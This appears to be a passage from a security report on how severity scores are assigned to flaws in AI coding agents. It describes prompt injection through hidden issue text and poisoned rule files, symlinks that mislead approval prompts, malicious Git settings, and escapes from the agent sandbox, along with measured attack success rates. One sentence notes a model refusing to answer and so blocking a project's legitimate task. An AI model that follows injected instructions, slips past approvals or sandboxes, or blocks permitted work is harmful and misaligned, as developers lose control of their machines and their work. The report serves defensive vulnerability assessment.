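Two very similar flaws in other tools have different severity labels because different bodies scored them. One is in Claude Code and the other is in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. In both cases, when a developer starts the tool inside a malicious project, the project's commands run without the developer's agreement.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists two scores for the Claude Code flaw. GitHub used CVSS version 4.0, rated user interaction as Passive and gave 8.7. NVD used version 3.1, rated it as Required and gave 8.8. Both scores are high, and they differ by only 0.1 even though they come from different versions.

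MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, issued the record for the Codex flaw without a score. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) shows that CISA then added a 9.8, with User Interaction set to None. That setting is hard to reconcile with the description, in which the attack begins when a user runs Codex inside the malicious project. Changing it to Required gives 8.8, the same score as for Claude Code.

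Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw more strictly, rating the attack as Local with interaction Required in the vector on OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), which gives 7.8. Intruder describes an attack that switches off the assistant's confirmation prompts and lets the assistant run commands. An attacker could achieve close to the same with CurXecute, and both vectors have High for all three kinds of damage. The two-point gap between Microsoft's 7.8 and NVD's 9.8 for CurXecute therefore comes entirely from how the scorers described the way an attacker gets in.

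NVD sometimes gives the lower score. One Claude Code flaw let attackers write files in protected locations if the user had turned on automatic acceptance of edits. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 7.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 6.5 under CVSS 3. The 7.7 is GitHub's, since MITRE's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) shows that GitHub used version 4.0. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) attributes the 6.5 to NVD, which rated the impact on integrity as High and the impact on confidentiality and availability as None. The difference between high and medium may be due partly to the different CVSS versions as well as to NVD's judgement.

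A CNA's score can also look too low. NVD's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail* covers a Cursor flaw in which an installation dialog hid part of the command it was about to run. A user who clicked a malicious link and then accepted the dialog would run whatever the attacker had chosen. GitHub scored this 5.3, "medium", counting a small loss of confidentiality and no other damage. An analyst who rates the command's effects as High damage and the clicks as Active interaction would get 8.6 under version 4.0. GitHub may have scored only the dialog's failure to display information, which again raises the question of how much of an attack to count when scoring one flaw.

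### Forty GitHub scores checked by NVD

The disagreement over Cursor follows a pattern that has little to do with AI. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/04/2025* (2025) compares GitHub's vectors for 40 flaws in many kinds of software with NVD's own. Only five of the 40 vectors matched completely, although the two bodies chose the same value for 249 of the 320 individual metrics (77.8%).

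| Metric | Disagreements | NVD's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 2 of 40 | Network both times |
| Attack Complexity | 14 of 40 | Low every time |
| Privileges Required | 10 of 40 | Less access needed every time |
| User Interaction | 5 of 40 | None 3 times, Required twice |
| Scope | 14 of 40 | Changed 7 times, Unchanged 7 times |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability | 26 of 120 | More damage 16 times, less damage 10 times |

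GitHub rated attack complexity High for 17 flaws. NVD agreed on three and rated the other 14 Low, each time because its analysts had found no race condition, no secret specific to the target and no need to intercept traffic. This test is narrower than FIRST's definition, which covers any "conditions beyond the attacker's control that must exist" for the attack. An unreliable prompt injection meets none of NVD's three conditions, so an analyst who applies them strictly will rate its complexity Low.

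NVD usually changed the privileges rating because its analyst had found no need for privileges. This sounds more like a lack of information than a finding that the attack works without access. Similarly, in 13 of the 16 cases where NVD recorded more damage than GitHub, it explained that the available information listed no limiting factors. In the most extreme case, GitHub recorded no damage, for a score of 0, and NVD recorded High for all three kinds of damage, for a score of 9.8.

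Under FIRST's formula, NVD's vectors give a higher score than GitHub's for 25 of the 40 flaws, a lower score for nine and the same score for six. NVD's vectors produce five critical scores, and GitHub's produce one.

Forty flaws is a small sample from a CNA that published 7,895 records in 180 days, by GCVE's count. Still, the one-sided results for complexity and privileges closely match the Cursor table. When NVD overrules GitHub on either metric, it is probably applying its usual practice, so the reader learns little about that flaw. By contrast, disagreements about Scope are frequent but don't favour either direction.

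Low complexity is also the usual rating across CVE records. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 83.8% of more than 31,000 entries. The language models tested often confused None with Low for privileges, and descriptions often lacked the context needed to choose a value. GitHub's ratings for the Cursor flaws are therefore unusual, though they could still be right for an unusual kind of attack.

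### Experiments on human scorers

Organisations might score the same flaw differently because of policy or because they have different information. Experiments can separate these causes by giving many people the same description. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and asked most of them to score four flaws each under version 3.1. The flaws were common types such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

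The participants rated Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope inconsistently. Whether they answered correctly depended less on their work experience or knowledge of FIRST's documents than on the metrics themselves. Even so, 30% had never read the documents, and an assessment took about five minutes on average.

Nine months later, 59 volunteers scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person scored several flaws, so the share of individual ratings that changed could be well below 68%. Volunteers may also differ from other scorers. Still, the result shows that disagreement isn't limited to rival organisations, because these people disagreed with their own earlier answers.

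The study has less on complexity and privileges, which account for most of the gap between GitHub's and NVD's scores on Cursor. In a preliminary survey of 18 experienced scorers, the researchers found that answers on these metrics depended heavily on knowledge of the product and how people install it, so they concentrated on metrics that need less context. An analyst who has never used a coding agent would have the same problem judging how likely a prompt injection is to succeed.

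Wunder and colleagues also summarise two older experiments that used NVD's scores as the standard. Holm and Afridi's 2015 study, with 384 participants, found that 38% of assessments under version 2 gave a different severity from NVD's. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues asked 73 people to score 30 flaws under version 3.0. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but the scores of the two better groups also varied widely. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying its correct value.

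Both experiments measured agreement with NVD, which can be wrong. Their findings support treating a score as one analyst's judgement, with a range of plausible scores around it. People who work with CVSS seem to be familiar with this. Of Wunder's participants, 85% found the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

### NVD's new policy

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding second scores because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up.

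NVD now gives priority to three groups: flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a US executive order. It still lists other flaws, but doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis. An AI coding tool might qualify as critical software, because the definition includes programs with direct or privileged access to computing resources. NVD's process page doesn't specify whether coding tools meet the definition.

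Even for a flaw in a priority group, NVD's analysts now assign a version 3.1 score only if there isn't a score already. They may still add one if they notice that the existing score conflicts with CVSS guidelines or public information. Anyone, including a security team that doubts a vendor's rating, may also email NVD to request a separate score, but NIST will schedule the work only as resources allow.

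The change affects who decides whether a flaw is critical. Four of the five Cursor flaws in the table became critical only because NVD added a second score. If the new policy had applied when GitHub published them, all five might be rated only "high" today. The number of critical flaws could therefore fall after April 2026 because fewer flaws get a second score, even if the tools are no safer.

NVD still gives some vulnerabilities a second score. Akaoma shows that NVD gave CVE-2026-50549 a 9.8 by 26 June 2026, a day after the CVE's publication, although GitHub had already scored it 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0. An analyst may have found GitHub's score unsupported, someone may have requested another, or NVD may have wanted a version 3.1 score to go with GitHub's newer one. Both scores are in the critical range, so in this case GitHub, the CNA, had already rated the flaw critical.

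CISA can also supply a score when a CNA leaves it out. It gave the Codex flaw its 9.8 on 16 April 2026, one day after NVD's new policy began. In October, GCVE still listed NVD's analysis as pending, so there was no other score to compare with CISA's, which relied on a questionable choice about user interaction. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), on another Codex flaw, shows GitHub's score of 8.6, no second score, and an NVD status of "Deferred".

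When a record has only one score, readers can test it by changing the metrics scorers most often disagree on. Changing Attack Vector from Local to Network raises Microsoft's score for the Copilot flaw from 7.8 to 8.8. The score becomes critical only if User Interaction also changes from Required to None, so the label depends on whether the attack requires a developer to do anything.

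## Listing what the attacker needs

An attacker prerequisite is anything that must already be true, or that the victim must do, before an attack can work. A CVSS vector records only some prerequisites, so two flaws with similar scores can differ greatly in how hard they are to exploit. A reader can account for the rest by listing everything the attack requires and comparing each item with how their own team works.

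### Six prerequisites

Most attacks on AI coding tools need some or all of the following, in roughly this order.

| What the attacker must do | Easier when | Harder when | CVSS metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place hostile material | Strangers can post it, as in a public issue | The attacker must hand over files or get into a private project | Attack Vector and Privileges Required, but only in part |
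| Have the tool read it | The tool starts by itself, or loads files as soon as a folder opens | A developer must pick that project and ask for something that leads to the file | User Interaction |
| Have the model follow it | The tool acts without consulting the model | The model usually ignores or reports hidden instructions | Attack Complexity; in version 4.0, possibly Attack Requirements |
| Pass any approval or sandbox | Nobody is watching, or the flaw bypasses the safeguard | A person must accept a command that looks wrong | User Interaction; Scope in version 3.1, effects on other systems in 4.0 |
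| Reach something valuable | The machine holds passwords, keys or the right to change code | The machine is disposable and has no secrets | Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability |
| Repeat at scale | One post or one poisoned project reaches many victims | Each victim needs separate preparation | None in the base score |

The best place to start is with the advisory's limiting phrases, such as "only in headless mode" or "if the user has enabled". Each should become a plain statement of who must do what. The reader can then mark whether the attacker can do it alone, developers do it anyway in ordinary work, or it takes an unusual choice. If an advisory describes two attack routes, each needs its own list, because one score may cover both. If the advisory omits a step, "unknown" is a better entry than NVD's worst-case assumption.

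CVSS is weakest on the first and last rows. Neither Privileges Required nor Attack Vector records how hard it is to get a developer to download a particular project. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that attackers can buy fake stars to make a malicious project look popular, or take over the account of a trusted project's maintainer. Both methods would produce the same vector as a malicious project that nobody finds.

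Placing text on GitHub is much easier, since anyone with an account can open an issue on a public project. GitHub also lets authors include comments that the web page doesn't display but an agent receives in full. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for such hidden text and found 43 attacks. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, some on issues that maintainers had closed. Nine attacks named the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers could look up in the project's public workflow files. A company can make these names harder to find by keeping its workflows private, but the base score doesn't reflect this.

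Version 4.0 does have an optional metric, Automatable, that covers the last row, but it doesn't change the score. CISA makes a similar yes-or-no judgement in its own entries, and recorded "no" for CurXecute and "yes" for the Gemini CLI flaw described next.

### Gemini CLI's 10.0

On 24 April 2026, Google published an advisory that gave a vulnerability in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, the maximum score of 10.0 under CVSS version 3.1. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the vector, which is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C with High for all three kinds of damage. Google issued a CVE two months later and scored the vulnerability 10.0 again under version 4.0, according to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026).

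Google limited the impact to headless mode, in which the program runs with nobody at the keyboard. Projects use this mode in continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that check each proposed change to the code. Older versions of Gemini CLI trusted whatever folder they started in when they ran this way, and they loaded any settings they found there. For a public project that used Gemini CLI to review strangers' contributions, the list looks like this:

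- To place the material, the attacker opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. A free GitHub account is enough.
- The project's own workflow starts Gemini CLI on the proposed files, so nobody has to be persuaded to open them.
- The model plays no part, because the malicious settings cause the command to run.
- No approval prompt appears. Novee Security, which reported the flaw, told readers that the command ran before the sandbox had even started, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.
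- What the attacker can reach depends on the job. CI agents often have access to tokens and other secrets, according to Nakibly and Babo.
- The attacker can send the same pull request to many projects.

For that project, 10.0 is a fair rating for the flaw. It is unclear how many projects were in this position. Some maintainers run such jobs only for trusted contributors, or withhold secrets from jobs that a stranger's pull request starts, and either precaution takes away something the attacker needs. CISA had recorded no exploitation when the CVE came out, and OpenCVE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) lists an EPSS estimate below 1%.

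The same advisory covers a second route with different prerequisites. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every action automatically, and projects could pair it with an allowlist of the few commands the agent may run. In that mode, older versions ignored the details of the allowlist, so allowing one harmless shell command allowed any shell command. An attacker could exploit this by hiding an instruction in the text of an issue, which is even easier to submit than a pull request. But the attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the allowlist permitted shell commands. An analyst who scored this route alone might reasonably choose High for Attack Complexity, which under version 3.1 would give 9.0 instead of 10.0, the only score the advisory shows.

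When a developer used Gemini CLI interactively, the tool already required them to explicitly trust a folder before it would load the folder's settings. An attacker therefore had to get the developer to download the project, start the tool inside it and accept the trust prompt.

The flaw also has a much lower score, which seems to describe a case like this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists 10.0 under CVSS version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537*, from a company that sells patching software, gives the metrics behind the 7.8, including a Local attack vector and User Interaction Required. Those values fit an attack on a developer who opens a malicious folder, but the CVE's description covers only "headless CI platforms", where the workflow starts on its own. The 7.8 is therefore hard to defend as a score for this flaw, although it is closer to what most individual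 users of Gemini CLI might have feared.

The list is also useful after the patch. Fixed versions require explicit trust in headless mode too, and Google told projects with trusted contributors to restore the old behaviour with a setting. A project that turns this setting on and also accepts strangers' pull requests, without the extra hardening Google recommends, may recreate the conditions the original attack needed. A scanner that checks only the version number would miss this.

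### GitSpawn needs an unusual delivery

In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in coding agents, which it named GitSpawn. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, keeps each project's settings in a hidden folder named .git. One of those settings can specify a program for Git to run. The agents call Git in the background to check which files have changed, and if an attacker wrote the settings, Git runs the attacker's command with the developer's privileges.

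After delivery, the attacker needs almost nothing else. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the workspace trust prompt, The Hacker News reported, and in Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in. The command runs without the model, so even an agent that never fell for prompt injection would be vulnerable.

The hardest part for the attacker is getting the project folder to a developer intact. When a developer clones a project (copies it from a server such as GitHub in the usual way), Git creates new settings and leaves the attacker's behind. Manifold explained in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* that "a shared .zip, a shared drive, a sync folder, a USB stick" can deliver the folder intact. Colleagues and consultants do share projects this way, but a stranger would have to persuade someone to accept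 the files, and an attack on thousands of people would need a channel that delivers whole folders to all of them.

Only one of the findings, a flaw in the open-source agent goose, has a score. GitHub rated it 7.0 under CVSS 4.0. According to the goose advisory, the attack works without a submitted prompt, a model call, a tool approval or a trust prompt. Those facts alone would suggest a higher score, but the developer must already have the attacker's folder and run goose's review command in it. A consultancy that receives client projects as archives routinely works in folders from outside, so 7.0 may understate its risk.

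An attack on CVE-2026-26268, the Cursor flaw that GitHub's record scores 8.1 and NVD scores 9.9, is much easier to spread than GitSpawn because an ordinary clone can deliver it. In Novee's account, the developer clones a public project, opens it in Cursor and asks for an explanation of the code. An instruction file in the project then gets the agent to perform a routine Git operation, which triggers the attacker's command. The attack fails if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

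The GitSpawn weakness seems to have been easy to find. Three unrelated research groups reported the same kind of flaw in OpenAI's Codex, and the security company Sonar had described it in Claude Code in April. FIRST's rule that analysts should assume the attacker already knows about the flaw looks sensible here.

### How often the attack works once the tool is exposed

The third row of the checklist is the hardest to fill in for flaws that rely on prompt injection, because advisories almost never include a success rate. Researchers have measured some success rates, and they vary widely.

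Zhu and colleagues planted malicious code in 20 real open-source projects and asked coding agents to work on them. The main experiment had 1,920 runs, all with Codex and the model GPT-5.4. An attack counted as successful if a server standing in for the attacker's received a particular file from the machine. Success depended heavily on the task:

| Task given to the agent | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
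|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The agents tended to inspect setup files but run test files. Adding security rules to their instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

In a smaller comparison without added instructions, Codex lost the file in 44.7% of the test-running tasks. OpenCode, another coding agent running the same model, lost it in 13.1%, so the program around the model made a large difference. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 lost it in 12.2%.

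These rates reflect more than obedience to hidden instructions, because the attackers' material was code. A developer who ran the poisoned tests by hand would have lost the file too. The researchers also distinguished reading the poisoned file from running it. In the Codex comparison, the agent read it in 72.3% of the test-running tasks, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. Tasks with both a read and a successful attack were therefore 37.1% of the total, but the overall success rate was 44.7%. The remaining successes must have come from runs in which the agent ran the file without reading it. A checklist that requires the model to see the malicious material would miss these cases.

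*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, tests prompt injection more directly. Standard injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The other attack surfaces in the study had 30 cases each. If the injection set was the same size, the two tools differed by only two cases, too few to rank them. Claude Code also completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks under attack (36.7%, compared with 70.0% for Codex), so fewer injections may have succeeded partly because it did less.

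#### Attempts by people

Rates are much lower when researchers count every attempt, including the bad ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. An attempt succeeded only if it caused a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since replaced both.

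A success rate of 0.5% per attempt doesn't by itself make Attack Complexity High, because it mixes clumsy attempts with skilful ones, while the CVSS rating depends on how reliably a finished attack works. The rate is a better guide to how long an attacker would need to practise. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance, an attacker would need 139 tries for an even chance of at least one success at 0.5%, and eight tries at 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues also found strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models, so a success against one target can help with the next.

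Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub. They gave each attack to five models set up as the kind of agent it targeted, provided imitation tools, and recorded which ones the models tried to use. Four models never carried out a hidden instruction. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, was the smallest and fastest, and it carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort new issues, a job for which projects have good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

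The zero success rates are encouraging, but each is based on only one response to each of 43 items. If the attacks were independent, a true success rate of almost 7% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Claude Opus 5.5 also returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which blocked the project's legitimate task along with the attacker's instruction.

#### The 84% figure

People still quote a much higher success rate, 84%, from 2025. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) introduced AIShellJack, a set of 314 attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The later summary *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) gives success rates from 41% to 84%, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each test began with a poisoned rule file already loaded. Rule files hold a project's standing instructions, which models are supposed to follow, so this setup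 especially favoured the attacker. The 84% is a historical figure and shouldn't be used as the success rate for a current tool reading a stranger's issue.

The 2026 tests mostly favour GitHub's rating of High for CurXecute's Attack Complexity over NVD's Low, because the attacks in them didn't work reliably against any tool. But GitHub and NVD were scoring a tool from the summer of 2025, and AIShellJack tested models from about that time. Its results make NVD's rating more plausible than the 2026 tests do, though the Slack message used in CurXecute has less authority over a model than the rule files used in AIShellJack. Only a test of the actual attack could rule out either rating.

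### What the tests give the attacker for free

A laboratory has to start somewhere, and researchers usually begin after the attacker has completed several steps.

| Test | What the attacker gets for free | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A poisoned project on the victim's machine, an agent that needs no approvals, and an open connection to the attacker's server | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task |
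| *AutoRedClaw* | Hostile text in material the agent handles | 16.7% and 23.3%, by tool |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Text already in the agent's conversation, sight of that conversation, and knowledge of the exact action to cause | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt, by model |
| Nakibly and Babo | An agent that reads the item and has a shell tool available | 0% for four models, 19% for one |
| *Your AI, My Shell* | A poisoned rule file that the tool has already loaded | 41% to 84% |

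None of these tests measures how likely a developer is to encounter the hostile material, so critics who call high ratings theoretical are right that a laboratory success rate is not a victim's chance of being attacked. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which they describe as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Approvals are the other large omission. Zhu and colleagues deliberately tested agents that could do everything without asking, and left other settings to future work. Their rates apply to a CI job or a developer who has turned the prompts off. The rate should be lower for someone who reads every request before accepting it, but nobody in these studies measured the difference. Flaws such as GhostApproval, which defeats the approval step, would make that difference smaller.

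Some test conditions limit the attacker instead. Nakibly and Babo judged each model on one response, so an attack that needed several steps had little chance to develop. Zhu and colleagues used a few fixed pieces of malicious code and didn't adapt them to the model. A determined attacker could do better than either test suggests.

### One developer and 100,000 developers

A success rate is more useful when considered with the other steps in the attack chain. The inputs below are assumptions to show the arithmetic for one developer and one attack campaign. They aren't estimates for any real flaw, although the 20% for the model is close to the *AutoRedClaw* results.

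| Step | Assumed chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| Hostile material reaches a place the developer's tool could read | 2% |
| The tool reads it | 50% |
| The model follows it | 20% |
| The action passes approvals and the sandbox | 25% |
| The attacker reaches something valuable | 80% |

The chance that the attack succeeds against this developer is 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. A team of 20 such developers would expect 0.008 victims per campaign, or one victim in 125 such campaigns. If the same campaign reached 100,000 such developers, the attacker would expect 40 victims.

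Changing the assumptions shows which prerequisites matter most.

| Change | Chance for one developer | Expected victims among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| A better model follows the instruction only 1% of the time | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
| A flaw removes the approval step (25% becomes 100%) | 1 in 625 | 160 |
| A flaw needs neither the model nor an approval, but the material reaches only 0.01% of developers | 1 in 25,000 | 4 |

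The third row represents a flaw that bypasses a safeguard. It makes every other part of the attack four times as productive, which is a good reason to take such flaws seriously even when each developer's chance of becoming a victim is small. The last row resembles GitSpawn. Its technical conditions are the easiest in the table to meet, but it produces few victims because few people receive the folder.

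Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is estimated for cases where the earlier steps have already happened. Developers who download unfamiliar projects may also be more likely to approve commands without reading them, in which case the approval figure should be higher than the average for all developers. An attack with a second route, like the one on Gemini CLI, needs a second chain of estimates.

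The expected number of victims also doesn't show how much the actual number may vary. Developers who use the same version of a tool share the same model, so a particular piece of wording may work on nearly all of them or almost none. If the 20% is the chance that the wording works on everybody, the attacker would get about 200 victims one time in five and none otherwise. The average is still 40, but an attacker who first tests the wording on their own copy of the tool can release only wording that works.

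## Testing the vendor's threat model

Many attacks on AI coding tools depend on a developer trusting a folder or approving an edit. Vendors disagree about whether that step makes the developer responsible for what follows. If it does, the tool worked as designed and there is no vulnerability to score, however severe the damage. To judge such a dispute, a reader has to work out what the vendor promised and whether the demonstrated attack broke that promise.

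### Six tools and one misleading file

GhostApproval, which Wiz disclosed on 8 July 2026, is the best case to start with because Wiz reported closely related behaviour to six vendors and got very different responses. In the attack, a malicious project contains a symlink disguised as a settings file. The symlink points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, such as the list of keys that allow login. The project's README asks for a settings change, and a developer who tells the assistant to set up the project may give the attacker lasting access to the computer.

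Attackers have abused symlinks for decades, but the problem in the approval step is newer. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a test in which Claude Code's model correctly identified the file in its reasoning as a shell configuration file, but the prompt on the developer's screen requested approval only to edit "project_settings.json".

| Tool | What the developer could do before the write | Wiz's severity | Vendor's response by 8 July |
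|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Nothing; an Undo button appeared afterwards | High | Fixed, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | Nothing; Accept and Reject buttons appeared afterwards | Critical | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | Nothing; no prompt and no undo | Critical | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Cursor | Accept or refuse an edit shown under the link's name | Critical | Fixed, CVE-2026-50549 |
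| Google Antigravity | Accept or refuse an edit shown under the link's name | Critical | Fixed, CVE pending |
| Claude Code | Accept or refuse an edit shown under the link's name | Disputed | Rejected |

The six tools failed in two ways. Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment changed the file before the developer could approve or reject the change. Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code asked for approval first but named the wrong file. Anthropic's defence of Claude Code, that the developer had approved the change, would not have worked for the first three tools because they did not wait for approval.

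#### Amazon's 8.5 and Cursor's 9.3

Amazon scored its own flaw 8.5 under CVSS version 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-12958 Detail* (2026) lists the vector, which differs from the vector for Cursor's 9.3 in only two metrics. Amazon chose Local for attack vector and Passive for user interaction, while the Cursor vector has Network and None. The gap is wider under version 3.1, where CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists 7.8 for Amazon's flaw and NVD gave Cursor's 9.8.

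Most of this gap exists because the two CVEs cover different attacks. Amazon's covers the attack Wiz demonstrated, in which a developer opens a project that already contains the link. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes an attack that starts after the attacker has taken over the agent. The agent creates the link itself and makes Cursor's check on the file's location fail. Cursor then writes the file without asking for approval. Wiz cites this CVE for its own finding, although the developer in Wiz's test clicked Accept.

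Cursor's critical score therefore doesn't describe the behaviour Wiz found. Changing the attack vector to Local and the user interaction to Active, to reflect the deliberate click, would lower the score to 8.4 if the other metrics stayed the same. That is only 0.1 below the score for Amazon Q, which had no consent prompt. Under CVSS 3.1, both would score 7.8. So consent can determine whether a flaw gets a score, but it has almost no effect on the number.

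Wiz published no vectors for the three tools it labelled critical without a CVE. If an analyst scores them the way Amazon scored its own flaw, all three rate as high rather than critical.

### What Anthropic and Wiz disagree about

Anthropic answered Wiz's report within a day, calling the attack "outside our current threat model". It pointed out that the developer had confirmed trust in the folder when the session started and then approved the edit. It closed the report as "Informative".

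A good argument for this position is that a developer who builds or tests a malicious project runs the attacker's code with or without an AI tool. If a vendor had to treat everything in a trusted folder as hostile, almost any build script would count as a vulnerability, and the trust prompt would serve no purpose.

Wiz replied that consent depends on accurate information. A developer who approves a change to a project's settings hasn't agreed to change the keys that control access to the machine, and Wiz called such consent "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz seems right about the second approval. The first approval supports Anthropic's position less than it seems to, because the developer trusted a folder and the file that changed was outside it.

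Wiz also pointed out that Google, Amazon and Cursor had all fixed the problem, but this is weaker support than it seems. Amazon's tool wrote the file before asking, so Amazon never had to decide how to treat a misleading prompt. Cursor's CVE covers an attack with no prompt. Google is the only remaining example, and it took the opposite view of a similar report. *SymJack* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack in which a developer approves copying what looks like a video, and a symlink makes the copy change the tool's own configuration. Google classed this as a user attacking themselves. OpenAI called it theoretical because the user approves the command, and Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier symlink report.

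#### What the documentation promised

Anthropic's own documentation supports Wiz. In June 2026, Anthropic told users that Claude Code could not change files in parent folders "without explicit permission". It described writes as "strictly confined to the project scope" and called this a "clear security boundary". Approving a prompt that names a file inside the project doesn't give explicit permission to change one outside it.

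By November, Anthropic had replaced this with a narrower promise. On the page, it now describes the boundary as "a permission prompt" and says that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user can. This is closer to its February position. But Anthropic still promises that in Manual mode, where the user approves each action, Claude Code will show a prompt before its file tools write outside the folder. To do this reliably, Claude Code must work out where a link leads.

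#### The warning that came before the report

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that it had already added a symlink warning to the approval dialog for edits. An internal review had prompted the warning, which shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Anthropic also said that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

This counters any suggestion that Anthropic rejected the report and then quietly copied its recommendation. It also means Anthropic had considered the hidden target worth fixing, although vendors often strengthen a product without accepting that it was vulnerable.

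Wiz, however, first noticed the problem on 10 February, after the warning had shipped, and lists 2.1.42 as the affected version. Either the warning missed the case Wiz tested, or Wiz's screenshots came from an older version than the one it lists. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow the link and warn the user. In May, Adversa AI found that version 2.1.128 still hid the real destination when the agent copied a file with a shell command, which a warning about edits wouldn't necessarily cover. The next version added warnings, but in one case Adversa AI tested, the sensitive folder's name appeared only in a secondary option.

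#### A CVE for a different flaw

The record doesn't support the claim in *GhostApproval* (Callahan, 2026), a news article about Wiz's findings, that Claude Code received CVE-2026-39861 and a patch in version 2.1.64 for this issue. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, a command inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project. Claude Code's main program, which ran outside the sandbox, would later follow the link and write there without a prompt. In the GhostApproval issue, the link arrives with the project and the developer sees a prompt. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* credits the discovery to another researcher, philts, and Wiz's GhostApproval report lists no CVE for Claude Code.

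The link to CVE-2026-39861 is mistaken, but the CVE still helps clarify Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic did accept that a write through a symlink was a vulnerability when nobody had approved the write.

This Claude Code flaw also resembles the Cursor flaw rated 9.3 much more closely than GhostApproval does. In both, an agent under an attacker's influence creates a link and the tool writes through it without asking the user. GitHub scored the Claude Code flaw only 7.7 because it recorded an attack requirement and Passive user interaction, neither of which is in the Cursor vector. Wiz's page also lists a version 3.1 score of 10.0 for the Claude Code flaw, which is possible only if the attack needs no user interaction.

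### DuneSlide and the excluded attacker

Cursor's symlink flaw is one of two that Cato Networks named DuneSlide. Ravia (2026) explains in *DuneSlide* that Cursor 2.x ran the agent's commands in a sandbox without asking for approval. The sandbox let each command write to the folder it ran in. In the other flaw, CVE-2026-50548, the agent could choose that folder, and Cursor would add it to the permitted list without checking that it was in the project. An attacker could use either flaw to overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, after which commands would run without restrictions.

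By Ravia's account, Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected them four days later because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary integrations such as the one for Linear, an issue tracker. Cato appealed directly to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened the reports. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws. The CVEs followed in June. Cato scores both flaws 9.8, while GitHub scores the symlink flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0.

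Only Cato has described the rejection, so Cursor may have had further reasons, but the one Ravia reports is weak. It excludes one way for hostile text to reach the agent, but Ravia lists web search results as another. It also doesn't address the failure of the sandbox, which Cursor had substituted for approval prompts so that an agent could run commands unattended. How the attacker got control of the agent affects the difficulty of the attack but not whether the sandbox worked.

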